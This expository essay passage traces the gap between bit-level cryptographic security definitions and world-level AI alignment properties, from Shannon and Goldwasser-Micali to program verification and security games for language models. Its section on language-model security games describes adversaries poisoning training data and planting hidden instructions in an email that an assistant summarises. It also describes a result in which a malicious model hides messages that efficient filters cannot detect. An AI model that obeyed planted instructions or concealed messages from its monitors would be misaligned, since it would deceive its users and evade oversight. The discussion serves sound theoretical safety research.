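# The semantic gap between bit-level security definitions and world-level alignment properties

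## Bits, meanings and why they come apart (from 1948)

A cryptographic security definition is a mathematical statement about strings of zeros and ones. It describes how likely each string is to appear and how well an attacker can tell one source of strings from another. AI alignment is the field that tries to secure the properties people want from AI systems, which concern people and events. For example, an assistant should not harm or deceive its users, and it should do what they meant, which may not be quite what they typed. Cryptographers can often prove theorems about strings, but it is hard to extend those theorems to alignment properties because the same string can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another.

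Suppose an assistant prints "take ten tablets", and the right dose of the drug is 10 mg. The advice is correct for a patient whose tablets hold 1 mg each, but a patient whose tablets hold 10 mg each would swallow 100 mg, which is dangerous for this drug. The output bits are the same in both cases, and so are the input bits if both patients typed the same question without mentioning the tablet strength. No test that looks only at those bits can then tell the two cases apart.

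Real patients make this mistake with methotrexate, a rheumatoid arthritis drug taken once a week, which comes in 2.5 mg and 10 mg tablets. bpacnz's *Medicines safety* (2026), New Zealand prescribing guidance, lists confusion between the two strengths among the causes of accidental overdose. A weekly dose of 10 mg is four of the small tablets, but four of the large ones make 40 mg, well above the usual maximum of 25 mg. A single error rarely causes acute poisoning, since the gut can absorb only about 25 mg at a time, but repeated errors can kill. The guidance recommends writing the strength out in words on the prescription, which puts more of the context into the text. It also recommends prescribing only one strength at a time where possible, which changes the context itself, because "take four tablets" has only one meaning when there is one kind of tablet in the house. The US drug regulator,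 the FDA, has received reports of similar errors, some leading to hospital admission, with pharmacy-mixed versions of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. These versions vary in concentration, and users have to convert milligrams into other units.

### The basic terms

A bit string is a finite sequence of zeros and ones. The usual encoding of English text uses eight bits per character, so "take ten tablets", which has sixteen characters including spaces, is a string of 128 bits. A probability distribution over strings gives the probability of each possible string. If an assistant answers a question with "take ten tablets" nine times in ten and with "ask your pharmacist" otherwise, the two strings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

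A property is bit-level if the probability distribution of a system's input and output strings determines whether it holds. For example, "At most 95% of the answers mention tablets" is bit-level. "The answers poison nobody" is world-level because it depends on what the strings mean to someone or what they cause outside the system. The semantic gap is the difference between these two kinds of property. The two houses show it most clearly, because the behaviour at the level of bits is the same in both while the facts in the world differ.

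An adversary is whoever the designers assume to be working against the system. Usually they give it definite powers. An eavesdropper, for instance, may read everything that passes along a telephone line but cannot enter the building at either end. (Cryptographers make this exact with games that the adversary wins or loses.)

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must do. For a sorting program, it might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Someone could also write one for the assistant, such as "never print a number of tablets above ten", and prove that the program obeys it. The proof would hold in both houses, even though the patient in one of them would still be ill.

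In that specification, "tablets" does not yet refer to any particular tablets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes an interpretation as the information that has to be added before a sentence expresses something true or false. Its example, "He is killing all of them", is neither true nor false until someone adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons in his loft. The date also matters, because the loft will hold different pigeons tomorrow. The tablets in a cupboard can change too. If a shortage forces a pharmacy to switch a patient to stronger tablets, the number that was correct yesterday can be an overdose today. A larger problem is that a formal text can have several interpretations at once.

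Even when the meaning of the words is known, predicting what will happen next requires a world model, a formal description of how a system's outputs affect people and things outside it. For the tablets, a very small model is enough. It assumes that each tablet holds 1 mg, the patient swallows the printed number of them, and any amount up to 20 mg is harmless. From these assumptions, one can prove in a line or two that "take ten tablets" is safe. But any of them may be false for an actual patient, and one could not tell that from the proof.

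Security engineers call a part or an assumption "trusted" if its failure would void the guarantee without the proof showing it. The term doesn't imply that the part is trustworthy. The label on the tablet box is trusted whether or not the pharmacy is reliable, because everything else depends on it.

### Shannon leaves meaning out

Engineers separated strings from meanings deliberately. The classic statement is in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon took the basic problem to be reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He granted that messages often refer to things in the world, but wrote that these semantic aspects "are irrelevant to the engineering problem". His reason was that the designer of a telegraph line does not know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every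 possible message. The design depends on the set of possible messages and how likely each one is.

Shannon could then measure information by counting possible messages. If a sender chooses freely among 16 messages, the choice carries 4 bits, because 16 = 2^4. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and *N* relays store *N* bits, since together they have 2^*N* possible states. When some messages are more likely than others, a good code gives the likely ones shorter signals. Telegraphy already did this to some extent by using its shortest signal, a single dot, for E, the most common letter in English.

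Shannon also showed how closely text can resemble English when it is generated from frequencies alone. He first picked letters at random with equal chances, which produced gibberish. Then he gave each letter its frequency in English (about 0.12 for E and 0.02 for W), then took account of which letters tend to follow which, and finally used whole words. The last sample, which used only the chance that one word follows another, contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon considered that sequence "not at all unreasonable", though nobody meant anything by it.

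Leaving out meaning made the theory very general. Its central theorem is that a noisy channel with a capacity of *C* bits per second can carry information at any rate up to *C* with errors as rare as anyone likes, given a suitable code. No code can do this above *C*. The theorem applies to telegrams, music and pictures alike, and people can use it without knowing what the message is about. Cryptography later benefited in much the same way from leaving out meaning.

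### Weaver's three problems

A year later, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) reprinted the paper with an essay in which Warren Weaver separated three problems. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the sender's intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is how well the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way. In the tablets example, Level A is whether "ten" arrives as "ten", Level B is whether the patient thinks of the tablets the advice was about, and Level C is whether the patient gets the right amount of the drug. Most of what people want from an aligned system falls under Levels B and C. Weaver also noted that "desired" has no meaning without value judgements, and measuring a channel does not supply them.

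His best illustration of the difference between information and meaning is a choice between two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A transmitter can send 0 for the Bible and 1 for "Yes", so either message takes a single bit. The text of both messages is in the codebook, which the receiver must already have. If the sender and receiver have different codebooks, perfect transmission of the bit will not reveal the mismatch.

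Weaver thought that two people could not become completely sure they understood each other just by talking. If Mr. Y suspects that Mr. X does not understand him, he can ask, and Mr. X may reply "Certainly, I do". But Mr. X may not have understood the question, and any further check is one more message open to the same doubt. Weaver held that explanations can reduce the difficulty to a tolerable size if they use words that practice has already made reasonably clear, but that they can never remove it. The difficulty is more serious for a proof, which should ideally leave no doubt.

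Weaver suspected that the separation between the levels was artificial. Part of his argument is hard to dispute, because Levels B and C can use only the signals that get through at Level A, so every limit that Shannon found also applies to them. He also expected that a theory of meaning would need only minor additions to Shannon's diagram. One was a "semantic receiver", a second decoder between the ordinary receiver and the person at the end of the line, which would fit the message to the audience's capacity to understand it. That addition looks less minor now, because the decoder needs a description of the audience, and someone has to write that description and get it right.

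Engineers did not take up the challenge for most of seven decades. *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026) attributes the delay to the lack of a workable model of meaning that a transmitter and a receiver could optimise together. Semantic communication, the field that has since developed, typically trains an encoder and a decoder together so that the receiver reconstructs the meaning of a message rather than its exact bits. In the usual design, according to *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), the transmitter encodes meaning using a knowledge base, a store of facts that gives the transmitter and receiver shared context. Satellite links in service still work at Level A, which concerns only the accurate transmission of symbols.

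Theoretical work in this field helps identify what Shannon assumed. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that his framework takes the rules for encoding and decoding as known and fixed. *Semantic Communication Through the Lens of Context-Dependent Channel Modeling* (2026) treats his model as an extreme case in which messages and meanings correspond one to one. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) offers a theory of Level B that includes Shannon's as a special case and applies to parties whose logical vocabularies at least partly overlap. This work makes real progress on Weaver's second problem, but it relies on the two ends having something in common. If the shared store records the wrong tablet strength, the patient will take too much even though the encoder and decoder agree perfectly.

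### How security research came to speak of a "semantic gap"

In the early 2000s, security researchers took up the phrase "semantic gap" for a problem inside a single computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one, with its own operating system, called the guest. A much smaller program, the hypervisor, runs underneath the guest and shares out the real hardware. The hypervisor is a better place for a security monitor than the operating system, because an attacker who takes over the operating system can switch off a monitor inside it. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, reported that the Linux kernel had about 12 million lines of code and the Xen hypervisor half a million. Over roughly eight years, the public record of security flaws had gained 903 entries for Linux and 24 for Xen.

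Moving the monitor outside the guest, however, makes security rules harder to apply. People state these rules in terms of files, users and running programs, but a monitor below the guest can observe only the contents of memory and the operations of hardware devices. That is enough for some jobs. A hypervisor can record enough to replay everything a virtual machine did without interpreting what any of it was for. But even listing the running programs requires a description of the memory layout, so that the monitor can find the right regions and identify which bytes hold a program's name and which its owner. Researchers have written such descriptions by hand, extracted them from source code, and inferred them by watching a clean copy of the system. The descriptions also have to be updated, since a new version of Linux, or just a different compiler, can rearrange the same data.

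Jain and colleagues found that every existing solution assumed the guest operating system to be benign, even though monitors are often meant to cope with malicious guests. They concluded that the semantic gap had become two problems. Researchers had largely solved the engineering problem of reconstructing what the bytes represent when the guest behaves as expected, but the security problem of doing so without trusting the guest remained open.

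The tablet case is harder. The account missing from the virtual machine case can be found in the operating system's source code, which determines where a program's name is stored, but there is no source code for cupboards and patients. If the assistant asked about the tablets' strength, the inputs from the two houses would differ, but a patient can misread a label and a label can be wrong. The assistant could instead print only "ask your pharmacist". That rule refers only to bits and keeps both patients safe, but the assistant would never give a dose. Even this rule depends on the assumption that a pharmacist is within reach and will give the right answer. Can any definition turn a guarantee about strings into a guarantee about people without a trusted model of the world?

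## How cryptography defines secrecy without fixing what messages mean (from 1949)

A patient who writes to a doctor wants to hide an illness, and cares about the letters on the page only because they reveal it. Shannon described the aim of secrecy in similar terms in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), but he defined success using only probabilities. The paper, which grew out of a classified report he wrote in 1945, sets aside methods such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message. It studies what Shannon called "true" secrecy systems, which hide a message's meaning even from an enemy who intercepts the signal.

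Before intercepting anything, the enemy has some idea of how likely each message is. After seeing the ciphertext, which is the encrypted message, the enemy can work out new probabilities. A system has perfect secrecy if the two always agree. For every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*,

Pr[message is *m*, given ciphertext *c*] = Pr[message is *m*].

Suppose a doctor wants to send one bit, 0 for "take two tablets" or 1 for "take ten tablets", and an eavesdropper who knows the doctor's habits believes the doctor will mean 0 with probability 0.9. The doctor and the patient tossed a coin beforehand and kept the result secret. If it landed heads, the doctor flips the bit before sending it. The eavesdropper intercepts a 0. It is either an unflipped 0, with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or a flipped 1, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that the doctor meant 0 is therefore 0.45/0.50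 = 0.9, the same as before the interception.

This kind of secrecy requires a long key, which is the secret information the sender and receiver share. Every message must remain possible whatever ciphertext the enemy intercepts. A given key decrypts that ciphertext to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. The sender and receiver must therefore agree on a million secret bits before they can send a million arbitrary bits.

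### Encrypting a bit with 77 and 6

Public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, requires no shared secret. The recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a different key private for decrypting. Perfect secrecy is impossible in this setting because, as Reyzin's lecture notes *Encryption* explain, the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, so an eavesdropper with unlimited time could always recover it. Cryptographers instead require that nobody can extract the information in a reasonable time.

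Early public-key schemes aimed to make the whole message hard to recover. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) objected in *Probabilistic Encryption* that this was not enough. A function can be hard to undo on random numbers but easy to undo on English sentences. It can also leak part of a message while hiding the rest. People who play cards over the telephone need to hide each card's suit and colour as well as its full identity, but Lipton had found that a published scheme for such games leaked one bit about the hidden cards. If a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, an eavesdropper who knows the message is one of a few candidates can encrypt each candidate with the public key and see which result matches.

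Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, using squares in remainder arithmetic. A number *a* is a square modulo *n* if *a* and the square of some whole number leave the same remainder on division by *n*. The recipient picks two primes, here 7 and 11, and publishes their product *n* = 77 along with the number 6, which is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random number *r* that shares no factor with 77. Bit 0 becomes the remainder of *r*² on division by 77, and bit 1 becomes the remainder of 6*r*². With *r* = 2, bit 0 becomes 4 and bit 1 becomes 24. With *r* = 10, they become 23 and 61. Each bit has 15 possible encryptions.

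To decrypt 24, the recipient divides by 7 and gets the remainder 3. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 24 is not a square and the bit was 1. This works because a square times a non-square is never a square. *The Goldwasser-Micali encryption system*, a page of course notes, builds its account on this fact. An eavesdropper who cannot factor *n* has no known quick way to recover the bit. A fast test identifies some non-squares without the factors, but it gives the same result for 4 and 24 because 6 is a non-square modulo both primes. Anyone can factor 77, so a real key would use primes of a hundred digits or more.

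The security proof assumes, as Goldwasser and Micali stated explicitly, that without the factors no efficient algorithm can tell these squares from non-squares much better than by guessing. This assumption is trusted, but it concerns only numbers, not the things a message might describe, such as patients or cupboards.

### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security by comparing games. In one, someone draws a message at random from a known distribution and asks the adversary for the value of some function *f* of the message, such as its first letter or the number of tablets it mentions. Without the ciphertext, the adversary can do no better than guess the most likely value. In another, the adversary chooses *f* after studying the public key and also receives the ciphertext. A system is semantically secure if the ciphertext doesn't noticeably improve the adversary's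 chance of guessing correctly.

Reyzin's version has all the quantifiers. For every efficient algorithm *A* there is an efficient algorithm *B* such that, for every message source *S* and all functions *f* and *h*, there is a negligible function η with

Pr[*A* finds *f*(*m*)] − Pr[*B* finds *f*(*m*)] ≤ η(*k*) for every *k*.

Here *m* is a message drawn from *S*. Algorithm *A* gets the ciphertext of *m*, the public key, the length of *m* and *h*(*m*). Algorithm *B* gets only the length and *h*(*m*). The value *h*(*m*) stands for whatever the adversary already knows about the message. *k* sets the size of the keys, and "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *k*.

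A function of *k* is negligible if, for every positive constant *c*, it eventually stays below 1/*k*^*c*. For example, 2^−*k* is negligible, but 1/*k*¹⁰ is not. If an adversary with a negligible chance of success repeats the attack *k*⁵ times, which is still efficient, the total chance of success remains negligible.

*S*, *f* and *h* don't have to be computable. For example, *f* could be whether the computer program in the message ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general, or whether a patient who obeyed the message would end up in hospital. The ciphertext gives practically no help with either. It does reveal roughly how long the message is, which is why *B* gets the length too.

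### A game with two messages

Goldwasser and Micali's other definition is simpler. The adversary names two messages of equal length, such as "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets", each 16 characters long. A referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, and the adversary guesses which message it was. This is a security game, a precisely specified interaction that ends in one bit, win or lose. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the adversary's advantage is how far its success rate exceeds one half. An adversary that wins 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. The system is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible.

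In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) favours a "concrete" approach that does without the word "negligible". This approach gives the adversary's advantage as a number and leaves the user to judge whether it is small enough. An advantage of 0.9 means the adversary is doing well, while 2^−40 means it is doing poorly.

Nobody can list every efficient adversary, but Goldwasser and Micali showed that any eavesdropper who wins could also solve the problem of the squares. In the usual text encoding, the two tablet messages differ in just three of their 128 bits. Suppose an eavesdropper's program answers "ten" 30 percentage points more often when the message is the one about ten tablets. If the three bits are changed one at a time, at least one change must shift that rate by 10 points or more. Someone who wants to know whether a number is a square can put it in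 place of the encryption of that bit and encrypt the other 127 bits in the ordinary way. The rate at which the program answers "ten" will then differ by at least 10 points depending on whether the number is a square. If nobody can tell squares from non-squares, no such program exists.

### Three definitions that turned out to agree

Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved that semantic security, the two-message game and a third definition, due to Yao, are all equivalent. In Yao's definition, which is about compression, Alice wants to send Bob a long series of messages in as few bits as possible, and the encryption is secure if already having the ciphertexts does not let them save a non-negligible number of bits. Micali and colleagues took this equivalence as evidence that cryptographers had found the right definition. It is decent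 evidence, since guessing a function, telling two messages apart and saving bits are quite different starting points.

To prove one direction of the equivalence, suppose an adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart. Consider a source that sends only those two messages, with equal probability, and let *f* be the function that identifies which one was sent. The ciphertext then helps the adversary guess *f*, so the system is not semantically secure.

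Dodis and Ruhl (1999) gave a short proof of the other half in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*. Suppose a program finds *f*(*m*) from the ciphertext 95% of the time, when the best guess without the ciphertext is right 90% of the time. An attacker in the two-message game draws two messages from the source, receives an encryption of one, runs the program and compares its answer with the value of *f* for each message. If the answer fits exactly one message, the attacker picks that one, and otherwise tosses a coin. The answer fits the encrypted message with probability 0.95. It fits the other with probability at most 0.90, because that message had no influence on the ciphertext. The attacker therefore wins with probability at least ½ + ½(0.95 − 0.90) = 0.525.

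The comparison step works only if someone can check the value of *f* efficiently, so Dodis and Ruhl restricted the definition to such functions. They argued that a guess is of little use to an adversary who cannot check it. The restriction seems to lose little, because a system that is secure for every checkable *f* passes the two-message game, and the original theorem then extends the guarantee to every *f*.

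As first published, semantic security and the definition based on the two-message game were not quite equivalent. Sloan's thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), based partly on joint work with Micali, gives a counterexample. Goldwasser and Micali had given the system the distribution of the messages in advance. One could then design a system that is secure except when all *n*-bit strings are equally likely, in which case it sends the all-zeros and all-ones strings unencrypted. An adversary wins the two-message game by choosing those two strings. But they occur with a probability of only 2/2^*n*, so the system is still semantically secure. Sloan removed the mismatch by requiring a system to be secure without being given the message distribution.

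When people look up public keys in a directory, "every message" includes messages that depend on the key and, in the extreme case, the decryption key itself. The known proofs did not cover that case, so Sloan's version for directories covers only messages that someone could efficiently find given the public key.

Such definitions have helped both attackers and designers. Rogaway describes a scheme that the US National Security Agency released to provide both secrecy and protection against forgery, shortly after researchers had first defined that combined goal. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and so did another group. Rogaway explained that the people who broke it knew the definition, which made it fairly obvious that the scheme would fail.

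### Every meaning at once

The word "semantic" can mislead, because the definition doesn't require anyone to choose a meaning. It in effect treats a meaning as any function *f* from messages to values, and it covers all such functions. For example, *f*(*m*) could be the dose the patient swallows after reading *m*. This function is different in each of the two tablet houses, but a semantically secure system hides the values of both, and the sender does not need to know which house the message is going to.

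For the same reason, relabelling the messages doesn't affect security. The doctor and the patient could, for example, agree to swap "two" and "ten". More generally, let π be a one-to-one rearrangement of the messages that preserves their length and that a computer can quickly apply and undo. Encrypting π(*m*) is just as secure as encrypting *m*. If *x* = π(*m*), an adversary who could find *f*(*m*) from the new ciphertext would be finding *f*(π⁻¹(*x*)) from an ordinary encryption of *x*. This is another function of *x*, so the definition already covers it. In the two-message game, the adversary would name π(*m*₀) and π(*m*₁) instead of *m*₀ and *m*₁.

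π must preserve length because ciphertexts reveal it, and π must be quick to compute because people must be able to run the relabelled system. No other conditions are needed. Philosophers have a permutation argument that applies a similar relabelling to whole theories. Relabelling can endanger the patient without weakening secrecy. A patient who forgets about the code will read "two" and take two tablets when the doctor meant ten.

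It seems that a definition of harmlessness cannot cover every meaning the way a definition of secrecy does. Secrecy is a negative requirement, that the ciphertext does not help with *f*, and such a requirement can hold for every *f* at once. Noninterference, a rule about information flow inside computers, has much the same form. But "this output harms nobody" cannot hold under every reading, because for any string there is some code in which it is an order to do harm. Even a system that printed nothing but "hello" would fail. Someone therefore has to supply a particular *f*, or a limited family of them, to define harmlessness.

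### Why both houses get the same verdict

There is a short argument that no security game can tell the two tablet houses apart. The verdict of a game depends only on its transcript, the full record of the bits exchanged, together with any coins the referee tosses. Write *T* for the transcript. Then

Pr[win] = Σ Pr[*T* = *t*] × Pr[win, given *t*],

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts *t*. The rules of the game fix the second factor. If the two houses have the same distribution of transcripts, the first factor is the same too, and so is the sum.

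Suppose the assistant prints "take ten tablets" with probability 0.9 and "ask your pharmacist" otherwise, and that patients follow its advice. The probability of poisoning is then 0 in one house and 0.9 in the other. Any game meant to measure this probability gives both houses the same number, so it is off by at least 0.45 in one of them.

The argument also holds approximately. Suppose no test can separate the transcripts in two worlds with an advantage above δ, where advantage, in Rogaway's sense, is the difference between how often the test outputs 1 in each world. The referee's verdict is itself a test, so the probability of winning also differs by at most δ. If only very slow tests can separate the transcripts, any efficient referee will reach practically the same verdict in both worlds.

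One can add to the transcript, for instance by asking for a photograph of the label. Each addition rules out some of the dangerous cases and is often well worth having, but there is always another pair of worlds that would produce the same transcript.

### Putting the patient into the game

A designer might answer that the referee could simulate the patient. The referee would run the small world model of the tablets as a program, with a variable for tablet strength, and declare a loss whenever the simulated dose exceeds 20 mg. Harm would then be a bit-level property of this larger game, and one could prove theorems about it.

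Rogaway describes general frameworks in which cryptographers specify a task by writing down an ideal protocol for it. A real protocol is secure if it is at least as secure as the ideal one. For an election, the ideal might be an incorruptible official who collects the ballots and announces only the totals. This approach has been productive, and its proofs are rigorous. But people write the ideal protocol, and it may leave out things that voters want from an election.

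The theorem about tablets has the same limitation, because it concerns the simulated patient. Someone has to set the strength variable, and nothing in the original transcript shows whether it should be 1 or 10. The designer could require safety for both settings, but then the assistant may never recommend more than two tablets, and a patient with 1 mg tablets gets 2 mg of a drug whose right dose is 10 mg. The rule also doesn't cover a 50 mg tablet, since that was not on the designer's list. If the simulation's probability of harm is within δ of the real one, a proof about the simulation also applies to the house, give or take δ. But finding δ means comparing the simulation with the house, and no proof inside the game can do that. Safety proofs built on explicit world models make this dependence explicit.

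Secrecy has a milder version of the problem. Rogaway remarks that definitions "always embed a model", and that the standard model of cryptography leaves out the time real computers take, the power they use and the radiation they leak. An eavesdropper who measures a chip's power use may learn things that appear in no transcript. The definition also assumes that the sender has the right public key. Reyzin's notes point out that an attacker who slips in a different key can read everything. These gaps between bits and the world have caused real trouble, but they concern a fairly short list of facts about devices and keys. The effects of an assistant's advice on the people who follow it are much harder to list.

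### Security games for language models

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. In its two-phase system, LEARN produces a model from data, and INFER takes the model, a prompt and a context (such as system instructions or retrieved emails) and returns a result. A harm predicate φ then takes the prompt, context and result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

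Everything else depends on φ, which Villa and colleagues acknowledge nobody can program. They hold that for general-purpose systems, neither correctness nor usefulness "can be algorithmically defined". Their example is a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They also accept that φ may contain value judgements, and that users, developers and regulators may want different versions of it. If a developer's stated goal were to teach people that elephants can fly, an answer saying so would satisfy the developer's φ.

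They take φ as given and define two properties. A system is *p*-complete if φ accepts the result with probability at least *p*, whatever efficient algorithm chooses the prompt and context. That algorithm does not see the trained model, but it may draw on the same data sources. This is a demanding standard for a setting that is supposed to have no attacker, because the algorithm is free to ask only the hardest questions.

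The security game gives an adversary extra powers, which the designer switches on or off: reading the finished model, querying it, tampering with the training data, or planting text in the context. Planting text covers the case where an email in someone's inbox contains hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises it. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result. A further rule throws out trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The advantage is

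Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − *p*).

A *p*-complete system may fail with probability 1 − *p* even without an adversary, so an adversary's advantage is the probability of failure beyond that. If *p* is 0.98 and an adversary gets unacceptable results 5% of the time, the advantage is 0.03. The system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

The main theorem covers a system built from two models. A "creative" model generates a result, and a "boring" model checks it against the prompt, then either accepts it or replaces it with a blank. The creative model is responsible for meeting one requirement, φ₂, and the boring model for checking another, φ₁. If they are complete with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the combination is complete for both requirements with *p* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. Two models at 0.99 give at least 0.98, while two at 0.5 give no guarantee. For security, failure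 rates under attack add up in the same way, so if each model fails at most 2% of the time, the system fails at most 4% of the time.

The proof is only a sketch, and it seems to omit a case. Suppose the creative model proposes something that φ₁ forbids and the boring model correctly blocks it. Neither model has made a mistake, but the user gets a blank. The bound holds here only if φ accepts blanks in such cases. But if φ always accepts blanks, a system that never answers is perfect. So φ must also specify when a refusal is acceptable, which is much the same question as whether "ask your pharmacist" was an acceptable reply.

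Villa and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy of some private classifiers. Suppose a classifier learns from *n* labelled pictures of cats and dogs and treats "cat" and "dog" as arbitrary words. Suppose it also meets a strict privacy standard, under which nobody can tell from the trained model whether any single label was swapped, except with a small advantage ε. Then it is right with probability at most ½ + *n*ε. The proof swaps the labels one at a time. Each swap changes the model's behaviour only slightly, so the total change after *n* swaps is limited, but by then the classifier should be calling cats dogs. With 10,000 pictures and an ε of one in a million, the limit is 51%, barely better than chance. With an ε of one in a thousand, the formula gives a number above 1 and rules out nothing, so privacy and accuracy conflict only when the privacy standard is very strict. The example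 still shows that such a classifier gets the meaning of "cat" entirely from the labels people supplied.

In semantic security, *f* could be uncomputable without causing trouble. Secrecy has to hold for every *f*, and the equivalent two-message game doesn't use *f*, so a referee can run that game without evaluating it. An uncomputable φ does matter in the game of Villa and colleagues, because anyone who wants to know whether the adversary won has to find out the value of one particular φ.

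A further difficulty is that φ takes three strings as input. The prompt, context and result are the same in the two tablet houses, so φ returns the same value for both, and the invariance argument applies even though φ is not a program. One can add the tablet strength to the context, or use a different φ for each house. Villa and colleagues allow φ to depend on the application, but whoever chooses the φ for a house then has to know what is in the cupboard.

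Villa and colleagues discuss a related obstacle for filters, a 2025 impossibility result by Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and others. In this result, a malicious model hides a secret message in its answers that the judge of harm can read but no efficient filter can, so the filter cannot distinguish the harmful model from a harmless one. This is the invariance argument with "indistinguishable to any efficient observer" in place of "identical". Villa and colleagues reply that the adversary in this construction can redesign the judge of harm as well as the model, which conflicts with their notion of completeness. That seems a fair objection to applying the result to a φ fixed in advance.

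Once φ is given, the game forces a designer to state which powers an attacker has, and it separates the failures an attacker causes from those the system would have had anyway. The theorem on combining models never evaluates φ, so it holds for any φ that splits into two requirements, apart from the matter of blanks. Two teams that disagree about what counts as harm could therefore both use it. But the theorem lacks a foundation like the one Goldwasser and Micali had, a problem about squares that mathematicians have studied for centuries. It rests on the failure rates of the component models, which nobody has derived from anything more basic.

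In practice, people estimate such rates by using human raters or another model in place of φ. If this substitute disagrees with φ on 3% of the results from ordinary prompts, the measured failure rate on those prompts is off by at most 3 percentage points. But an attacker does not send ordinary prompts, and will look for cases where the substitute accepts a result that φ would reject.

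## Proving programs correct and the world outside the proof (from 1979)

In Villa and colleagues' game, someone has to supply φ from outside. Program verifiers try to write the requirement as a specification, then prove that a program meets it for every possible input. Tests can't give that assurance, since a program may fail on one input in a billion. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares testing software to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

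### Proofs that nobody reads

The first well-known attack on verification concerned what makes people confident in a proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, read it, restated it in their own words and used the result elsewhere, not because someone has produced a long chain of formal steps. This process is slow and fallible. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician, Heawood, read it closely enough to find the flaw.

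De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never get such readers, because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for any real program.

The prediction was wrong. Paulson describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as verified in all its functions. De Moura (2026, in *Lean*) reports that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean, got the result through the test suite, and then proved it correct for every input. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. A small program called its kernel checks each step of a proof, so patient readers aren't needed. MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026, in *Lean*)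 explain that trust is placed in the kernel rather than the proofs. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote a proof.

Another objection in the 1979 paper has held up better, though De Millo and colleagues thought it almost too obvious to state. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, but the program itself is formal. Getting from one to the other takes an informal step, which no formal proof can cover. They also pointed out that checking a program against a specification is most useful when the two are derived independently. In practice, when a program fails, its developers change the program to suit the specification or the specification to suit the program, so both can end up with the same mistake. Real specifications are also long enough for mistakes to go unnoticed. For example, the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000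 pay rates.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat noticed, among other things, that Khrushchev was in New York, and they did not order a counter-attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm.

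Smith argued that the designers at Thule could have proved their program correct and still had the alarm. Before writing anything, designers form a model of the situation, and in this case the model included missiles but not the moon. In the terms of that model, they then write a specification and a program that gives the steps for meeting it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Because this shows only that two descriptions agree, Smith wanted computer scientists to call it "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but none of how the model relates to the world, where the system acts.

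Smith agreed that one can always improve a model, for instance by adding the moon, but held that every model has to leave something out, because nobody can reason about a situation in all its detail. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal and miss bicycles, which contain too little of it. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic while a tractor was still halfway over the junction, because the system was designed for faster vehicles. Some omissions may be harmless, but a proof cannot identify the dangerous ones. Simulations don't help either, because people build them from the same model, and if the model leaves out the moon, the simulation can't reveal that the moon will set off the alarm.

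A specification can also be wrong even when the model is accurate. Suppose a program must split a number *C* into factors, and the specification requires it to produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. For 14, the user expects 2 and 7, but a program that always answers 1 and *C* returns 1 and 14 and provably meets the specification. If the specification's author then rules out 1 as a factor, the program may answer −1 and −14. Nothing about numbers is uncertain here, and the author knew what was wanted but failed to write it down.

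Smith noticed that when a system has human operators, designers tend to specify the wrong kind of property. Nobody can specify what the operators will do, so designers specify the machine's internal actions instead. They can prove that the machine will raise the level on a certain line by 3 volts, but people want it to launch a missile only if the attack is real, which is a world-level property.

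Still, Smith considered the proofs useful. People who attempt one have to spell out their model, and they find many mistakes on the way.

### Fetzer and the ten researchers

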